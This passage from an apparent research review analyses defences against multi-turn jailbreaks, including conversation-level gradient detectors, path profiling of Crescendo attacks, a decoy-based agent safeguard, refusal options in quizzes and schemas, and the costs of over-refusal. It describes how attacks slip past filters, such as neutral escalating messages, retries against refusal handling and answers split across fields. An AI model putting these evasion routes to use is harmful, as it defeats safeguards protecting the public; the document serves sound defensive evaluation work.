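A filter that checks one message at a time can miss an escalating attack, so an obvious remedy is to let it read more of the conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (September 2026) tried this with GradSafe, an existing detector for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's prompt with a compliant opening, "Sure", and computes the target model's gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its chance of writing that opening. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. If *g*(*x*) is the gradient for prompt *x*, and *u* is the average gradient for a set of known harmful prompts, then

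score(*x*) = cos(*g*(*x*), *u*).

A score close to 1 means the two directions nearly match. The calculation uses only the parameters that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, and it requires access to the model's weights.

To extend GradSafe to conversations, the experiment joined a fixed number of consecutive user messages into a window, scored every window, and gave the conversation its highest score. The detector ran before the model replied and never read any of the model's replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, the results depended heavily on which conversations it had to tell apart:

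| Attacks | Ordinary conversations | User messages per window | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written (MHJ) | Synthetic | 3 | 0.98 |
| Human-written (MHJ) | Real | 3 | 0.76 |
| Human-written (MHJ) | Real | 1 | 0.81 |
| Human-written (MHJ) | Real | All | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo | Real | 1 | 0.50 |
| Successful Crescendo | Real | 3 | 0.31 |

The synthetic conversations were 183 polite chats about cooking, travel and similar topics, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The real ones were 2,000 user chats from the public WildChat collection, chosen to match the lengths of the attacks. At a threshold where the detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats, it flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real chats contained jailbreak templates, so a few of those flags may have been correct, but probably not enough to make the detector usable.

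Reading more history made this detector worse on Llama, probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful one. On Qwen2.5-7B the detector worked best with the full history, but its AUROC was 0.59, little better than guessing.

The Crescendo results are the most worrying for escalation. An AUROC of 0.31 means that the detector usually scored a successful attack as safer than an ordinary chat. The attacker's messages were neutral and formal, and the harmful material appeared in the model's replies, which the detector could not access. Crescendo evaded the detector even though no attacker in the test tried to lower the score. Reading the history may still help. Husieva and Alvarez, who also used Llama-3.1-8B, found that harmful conversations were easiest to recognise when the model's states reflected the full exchange, including its replies.

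### Profiling the path of a conversation

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) predicts whether an attack will succeed from how the conversation changes from message to message, ignoring how harmful each message is. It represents each message as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, so that a conversation becomes a path. A simple classifier then makes the prediction from features such as the path's length, how direct it is, and whether sudden jumps come early or late.

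Researchers generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, with up to eight turns and two backtracks each, and 69.6% succeeded. The classifier's AUROC was 0.99, but nearly all of that came from the number of turns. Failed attacks always used all eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. A live monitor can't use this difference, because the total number of turns is unknown until the conversation ends.

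When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of longer conversations, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61, while Llama Guard 4, a harmful-content filter, scored 0.49. The path therefore seems to carry some early information that the filter misses.

However, the published percentages imply that the six-turn comparison included only about 640 of roughly 5,240 successful attacks, or 12%. The other 88% had ended sooner, so the test measures only how well the method predicts slow successes.

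The experiment also included no ordinary conversations, only attacks that worked and attacks that failed, so it gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary users. About two-thirds of the six-turn conversations that the classifier flagged were failed attacks, which a provider might want to catch anyway. Ozmen and Majumdar tested only Crescendo, and the attacker did not know about the profiling. An attacker who knew might disguise the path with a few off-topic messages.

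### A safeguard that misleads the attacker

In *Stateful Cooperative Agents* (August 2026), Li and colleagues put four cooperating GPT-5 agents between the user and the target model. The first estimates how suspicious the conversation is, giving older messages less weight, and can delay the reply or make it vague. The second writes harmless decoys that look like help. The third logs the attacker's behaviour, and the fourth chooses whether to monitor, delay, mislead, refuse or escalate.

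The main test used 5,200 prepared prompts based on 100 harmful goals. Li and colleagues report that the safeguard cut the multi-turn success rate by 69% on average compared with five other defences. Some of those defences were weak, so the best one for each model is a more useful comparison:

| Target model | Four-agent safeguard | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 2.8% |
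| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0% | 6.8% |

Compared with the best alternative defences, the average reduction in attack success rate is about 23%. The runner-up on DeepSeek-V3 only adds safety reminders to the prompt, but it did better than the four agents on reworded harmful questions, with an attack success rate of 7.9% compared with their 13.8%.

Li and colleagues explicitly exclude gradual attacks like Crescendo, so their results show how the safeguard handles persistent retries, not escalation. Decoys are still an interesting idea for both kinds of attack, because an attacker who receives a plain refusal knows the attempt failed and can try something else. A decoy hides the failure, at least until the attacker checks the answer with another model.

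On a separate test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, the safeguard missed 2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless inputs. It also added 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to each turn, which Li and colleagues consider an advantage because it slows attackers down.

### Why fixed scripts make a defence look stronger

The prepared prompts in that test could not change in response to the decoys. A real attacker can reword a blocked message, abandon a failing plan, or look for topics the defence handles badly.

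A defence can also get credit when a scripted attack stops making sense. If the model answers vaguely at turn 2, the scripted message at turn 3 may have nothing to refer to. The evaluator then records a success for the defence, although a human attacker would have asked a different question.

The circuit-breaker model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested had resisted nearly all single-turn attacks, but adaptive Crescendo succeeded against it in more than half of the runs. A fair test of a defence should therefore let the attacker practise against the defended system, with the same budget as against the undefended one.

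### Restoring refusal to a forced choice

Chen and colleagues tried three remedies for forced-choice attacks. The simplest adds a fifth option to the quiz, in which the model refuses to answer. They tested it on the English items that asked for a choice and an explanation:

| Target model | ASR without a refusal option | ASR with one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
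| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |

The option worked very well on every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely selected it. But it can protect only forms that the developer controls, such as a survey or an exam-tutoring tool, because an attacker who writes the form can leave the option out.

A safety preamble avoids that problem because the developer puts it in the system prompt, which an ordinary user can't edit. It lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 34.3% to 1.3%, as the refusal option did. Chen and colleagues tried the preamble only on GPT-4o, so it isn't clear whether it would help a model like Llama-3.1-8B.

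The third remedy was to retrain Llama itself. Chen and colleagues used 210 harmful quiz items paired with refusals and, to avoid the over-refusal that harmful examples alone had caused, 210 harmless quiz items in the same format. The results on 60 unseen items of each kind were striking:

| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on harmful items | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on harmless items | 86.7% | 93.3% |
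| Refusals of harmless items | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Retraining clearly fixed most of the problem on items like these. None of the 60 attempts succeeded, but the exact 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 0% to 6%. The unseen items had the same format as the retraining items and came from the same human-written Chinese set, so the pilot doesn't show whether the model would resist a differently worded quiz, a data record or a conversation that leads up to one. The model-written items would be a good next test, since they succeeded against models that had resisted the human-written ones.

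### Giving a schema a way to refuse

A schema for structured data can also include a refusal option, by permitting an output that means "declined". In the library record for the detective novel, the culprit field could accept either a name or "withheld". A separate status field would also work, preferably before the content fields, because the model writes in order and would then have to choose whether to answer before it starts answering.

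The rest of the application has to accept "withheld" as a valid answer. If the software treats it as an error and automatically asks again until it gets a name, the developer has built a best-of-*k* attack into the product. A model that declines 90% of the time will give the name within ten independent tries about 65% of the time.

Even when the format permits a refusal, the model may not refuse, as Llama's results show, so a filter still has to check the content of the fields, not just their form. The filter should read the fields together as well as separately, because a model can spread an answer over several fields just as it can over several turns of a conversation.

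Cartagena and Teixeira found runs in which a model refused in its text but made a forbidden tool call, which a filter that read only the text would have missed.

### What over-refusal costs

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and its harm is easy to underestimate because ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks.

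If one input in 1,000 were an attack, the four-agent safeguard, with its 2% miss rate and 9% false-alarm rate, would catch 98 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs and wrongly flag about 8,990 harmless inputs. Only about one flag in 93 would be correct. In Li and colleagues' test, more than 90% of the flags were correct, but half of the inputs were attacks. The best version of the gradient detector caught 51% of the human-written attacks at a threshold that flags 10% of real ordinary conversations, so at the same attack rate of one in 1,000, about one of its flags in 200 would be correct.

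False alarms also build up over a conversation. If a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, independently of the others, it will flag 18% of harmless 20-message conversations at least once. One mistaken refusal can lead to more, because models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier replies.

When a defence flags an innocent user, a decoy is worse than a clear refusal, because the user may believe a deliberately unhelpful answer instead of rephrasing the question or looking elsewhere. The four-agent safeguard also lowered the average answer quality score on a benchmark of harmless conversations, from 8.43 to 7.82 with GPT-5 and from 9.31 to 7.71 with DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues call the loss marginal, but it seems a lot to give up when a simple reminder protected DeepSeek-V3 nearly as well.

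Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that gives higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The component scores should be reported alongside the combined score, because a cautious model and a permissive one can get the same total.

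### A product is a model plus its filters

People usually meet a model inside a product, which may add a system prompt, filters on the input and output, and account monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes such layers, including training the model to behave safely, safeguards that block requests or replies, and monitoring. For a product with an output filter,

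product ASR = chance that the model gives harmful help × chance that the filter misses it.

If a model gives harmful help in 20% of attacks and its filter misses 5% of those replies, the product's ASR is 1%. An unfiltered model that gives harmful help in 1% of attacks has the same ASR. But the first product would become far more dangerous if someone bypassed the filter or used the model without it.

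Safety instructions in the system prompt can also help. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than through the API without a system prompt, in both single- and multi-turn tests. The claude.ai results may therefore not apply to products that use the API without a system prompt.

It is often right to test open-weight models without a provider's filters, because anyone who downloads one can run it that way. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) ran automated single- and multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models and found weaknesses in all of them.

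Testing the whole system is more realistic for a hosted product, but evaluators should record which part stopped each attack. Otherwise they can't tell whether a new version has a safer model or just a stricter filter. Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model.

### What developers and outside testers publish

Developers now routinely test models against multi-turn attacks, but their summaries often compare a model with its predecessor without giving a rate. Anthropic describes Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour as similar to Opus 4.8's, with some replies longer and more detailed than they should be. On a new multi-turn test about elections, Opus 5 had fewer failed and borderline replies. The company also says Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models on harmless single-turn requests.

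Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5, released a month earlier, to reflect changes in attackers' behaviour. It found that Sonnet 5 performed comparably to Sonnet 4.6 overall but tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation. That could help against escalation, since an early objection stays in the history unless the attacker can delete it.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. It bases this claim on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its staff and outsiders. OpenAI later added a caveat to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This caveat also applies to jailbreak tests.

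Newer models don't always resist jailbreaks better than older ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card for the two models, which were released in November. OpenAI had noticed that the models' resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the outside tester Gray Swan, measures how well safeguards hold up against single- and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The score is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. In reports from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the same test and 6.2% on the biological one. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It also funds its public assessments itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI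 and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

These headline scores combine single- and multi-turn attacks, so they don't measure escalation alone. They also cover only one attempt, so they don't show how much an attacker would gain from retrying. They aren't comparable with the 2.3% that UA.News reports for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, because that figure is for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

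FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures the attacker's cost instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. Cost is helpful for judging the threat from a determined attacker because it accounts for retries, which a one-attempt success rate leaves out. It doesn't show whether the weakness lay in the model or its filters.

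Format-lock gets much less attention. In one of its system cards, Anthropic divides its harmful-request tests into single-turn harmful requests, single-turn harmless requests and multi-turn conversations, with no separate heading for required formats. Neither developers nor public institutes appear to have published a test of any of the newest models that compares the same harmful requests in prose and in a required data format. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Tests that accept only free-form answers can similarly miss how a model behaves when a format is required. Developers could check this with little extra work by running their existing harmful and harmless requests a second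 time with a required format.
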